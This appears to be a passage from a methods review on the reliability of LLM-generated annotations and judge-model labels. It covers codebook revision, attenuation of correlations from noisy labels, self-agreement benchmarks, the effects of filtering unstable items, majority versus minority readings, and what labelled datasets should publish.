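In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, a clearer codebook (the set of rules that annotators follow) raised agreement between three human coders on one political science task from a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with those coders. Two older, small models did worse with the revised codebook, which was longer.

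The studies differ in who chose the new rules and who applied them. In the political science study, the three human coders were the researchers who wrote the revised codebook, so they knew which reading they intended. They and the models then relabelled the texts under the same new rules. In Han and Kim's study, the expert ratings still reflected the original guidelines. Disagreement between models is therefore a good way to find unclear clauses, but the people who define the concept should decide what those clauses mean. If the clarification changes the concept, the texts need new human labels too.

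### How noisy labels weaken later results

Researchers often use labels to study something else, such as whether essay scores predict students' later grades. Random noise in the labels weakens the correlation, an effect called attenuation. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ₁ · ρ₂)

The correlation between a perfectly measured quantity and the labels can't exceed the square root of the labels' reliability, which is √ρ₁ for single runs. For the six fictional texts, a single run has a reliability of 0.557, which limits the correlation to 0.75. The mean of five runs has a reliability of 0.863, which raises the limit to 0.93. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.45 with single runs and 0.56 with five-run means.

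These caps account only for noise between identical calls. Based on Sunkavalli's variance figures, two runs of the same model would correlate at about 0.91 on the Brazilian essays, but runs of two different models would correlate at only 0.72. The lower figure is the appropriate one if the label is meant to measure essay quality rather than one model's rating of it.

The formula also assumes that errors in the labels are unrelated to the other quantity. If two judge models both score long answers too highly, this shared error raises the correlation between their scores instead of lowering it.

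Unreliable human ratings weaken correlations in the same way. On one set of American essays, the best judge model correlated at 0.69 with a trained rater, while a second trained rater correlated with the first at only 0.62. A model's modest correlation with human scores may therefore be due as much to unreliability in the human scores as to errors in the model's.

With category labels, noise lowers measured accuracy. If 10% of the reference labels are wrong at random, a perfect classifier scores 90%. With two possible labels, classifiers with true accuracies of 95% and 85% score 86% and 78%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.

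### Self-agreement as a benchmark

When one judge model's labels serve as the reference for other judges, the natural benchmark is how consistently the reference judge gives the same labels across runs. Some of the other judges' apparent errors occur because the reference labels vary between runs, and rerunning the reference judge shows roughly how many.

Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as the reference in their May 2026 study of safety scoring. They counted how often smaller judges gave a rating of minor problem or pass to conversations in which GPT-5 had found a severe failure. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, did so in 44% of cases, and judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters did so in about 10%. When GPT-5 rated the same conversations again, it missed 4% of its own severe cases, so not all of the 10% can be attributed to the smaller judges.

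A reference judge's agreement with itself is a useful benchmark for another judge, but the other judge can exceed it. Suppose the reference judge labels an item "harmful" with probability 0.8. Two of its runs match 68% of the time, but a judge that always labels the item "harmful" matches a single run 80% of the time. Similarly, two runs of scores with a reliability of 0.557 correlate at 0.557, while a perfect measure of the judge's long-run average would correlate with either run at 0.75. The comparison should also use the same number of runs on both sides. If the reference label and the other judge's label are both five-run votes, the benchmark is the agreement between two five-run votes by the reference judge.

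Some projects use model labels to check human annotators. *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of car features mentioned in advertisements, scored 44 annotator accounts by their agreement with a language model. The researchers planned to flag annotators who agreed poorly with both the model and other people, but the annotators had too few records in common for this rule to flag anyone. The researchers then removed the two accounts that clearly agreed poorly with the model and replaced the labels on their 30 records with the model's. Kappa between the human annotations and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693.

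In this case, a manual review confirmed that both annotators had misunderstood the task. But replacing human labels with a model's labels raises agreement with that model regardless of who was right, so higher agreement is not evidence of better data.

### Dropping the unstable items

Many researchers remove the items that a stricter voting rule leaves unlabelled, which makes the dataset easier. Suppose 20% of a dataset's items are unstable, and compare two classifiers:

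| Classifier | Accuracy on stable items | Accuracy on unstable items | All items | Unstable items dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 60% | 88% | 95% |
| Y | 93% | 75% | 89.4% | 93% |

Dropping the unstable items raises both scores and also changes which classifier looks better.

Items that divide one group of annotators are usually hard for others too. *Observational Equivalence* compared models' labels with those of one human coder. In the studies where human coders agreed fairly well, the models matched that coder on about 89% of texts where two other coders agreed, and on 66% of texts where those two disagreed. A dataset that kept only the texts where the two coders agreed would make the models look much closer to human coders.

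*MUCH* (2025), a benchmark for methods that detect false claims in chatbots' answers, kept an answer only if GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave the same label to every claim. Kappa between human annotators was 0.797 before this filter and 0.922 after it. The filter removed 24% of the answers but 39% of the claims, because the two models have more chances to disagree on a long answer. The removed answers averaged 8.5 claims, twice as many as the rest. A detection method that fails on long answers would therefore look better on this benchmark than it should.

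Filtering can also raise a score by changing the mix of labels. After their four-of-five vote on cognitive distortions, Sharma and colleagues removed the texts with ambiguous labels. This left 2,369 of the original 2,530 texts for the most stable model and setting, and 1,888 for the least stable. They also trained classifiers on the original human labels of the remaining texts. The weighted F1 score for detecting any distortion was 0.768 on the larger set and 0.813 on the smaller one, but the score expected from random guessing also rose, from about 0.52 to 0.64. Adjusted for chance, the score fell slightly, from 0.515 on the larger set to 0.475 on the smaller one.

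Flagging unstable items and reporting results with and without them is safer than removing them. A researcher who must remove them should report how many there were and how they differed from the rest.

### Majority labels and minority readings

Some researchers object to majority labels because the outvoted reading may be just as defensible. *Observational Equivalence* says a model and a person may disagree because the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or the text and the rules allow both answers. With a majority label, the outvoted answer counts as an error even when both are allowed. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) adds that a benchmark with one label per item can't show whether a model reproduces the range of human judgments.

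The majority label also depends on who the annotators are. Of the 34 annotators in the study by Wang and colleagues, 16 called themselves liberal or very liberal and six conservative or very conservative. Annotators further to the right labelled more posts as hate speech and fewer as speculation. These trends were weak, but each post had only three annotators, so a different three could sometimes have produced a different ground-truth label.

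The objection is weaker when all the votes come from one model, because a split between runs may not match a split between people. Jingyuan Liu warns researchers not to mistake the effects of a prompt's phrasing for a new interpretation. *Observational Equivalence* found that disagreement between runs can reveal ambiguous texts, but that this method works better for some models than others. A split vote is therefore a reason for a person to read the text. If that person finds both readings defensible, the dataset should record both.

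Researchers who need a total can then report a range. Suppose 150 of 1,000 posts are ambiguous, and 200 of the other 850 are harmful. The share of harmful posts is 20% if all the ambiguous posts are counted as harmless, and 35% if they are all counted as harmful. *Observational Equivalence* recommends this and advises treating a text as ambiguous whenever nobody can rule out another reasonable label. If many texts are ambiguous, the range becomes too wide to be useful, but a single figure would be misleading.

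### What a dataset should publish

If a dataset gave only the median scores of the six fictional texts, nobody could tell the stable text B from text F, whose runs split between 1 and 5. A dataset whose labels come from repeated runs should include:

- **Every run-level score.** Users can then apply another cut-off or combining rule without paying for new runs. Failed replies and refusals should have their own code.
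- **The number of runs.** If the researcher stopped early on some items, the dataset needs the stopping rule and the count for each item.
- **The combining and tie rules, and when the researcher fixed them.** Someone who tries a vote, a median and a mean and keeps whichever agrees best with human labels will overstate that agreement.
- **The full prompt and all settings.** These include the rubric, the temperature, the reasoning effort and the order of the options in each run.
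- **The dates and the model identifiers.** The identifier returned with each reply matters as well as the name in the request.
- **The stability of each item.** Vote counts are enough for categories, and a standard deviation is useful for scores.

Researchers need to check that their settings took effect, as well as record them. Han and Kim found that one provider accepted their reply-format instructions in bulk requests but ignored them. In a test, none of 20 replies followed the format. Specifying the format in a different field of the request worked every time.

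Gautam and colleagues also recommend that researchers publish what their scores do not establish, such as legal compliance or safety in situations the test did not cover.

Sunkavalli's study shows that all this is affordable. Its 110,571 calls cost about $460, and its published files include the verbatim replies, both versions of each rubric, the analysis code and a list of departures from the original plan. Its weakest point is the evidence that the plan was written before the data were collected. Sunkavalli uploaded the plan to a public registry only after collecting the data, and the earlier timestamp comes from records under Sunkavalli's control. Registering the plan publicly before the first call is free and would prove that the plan came first.
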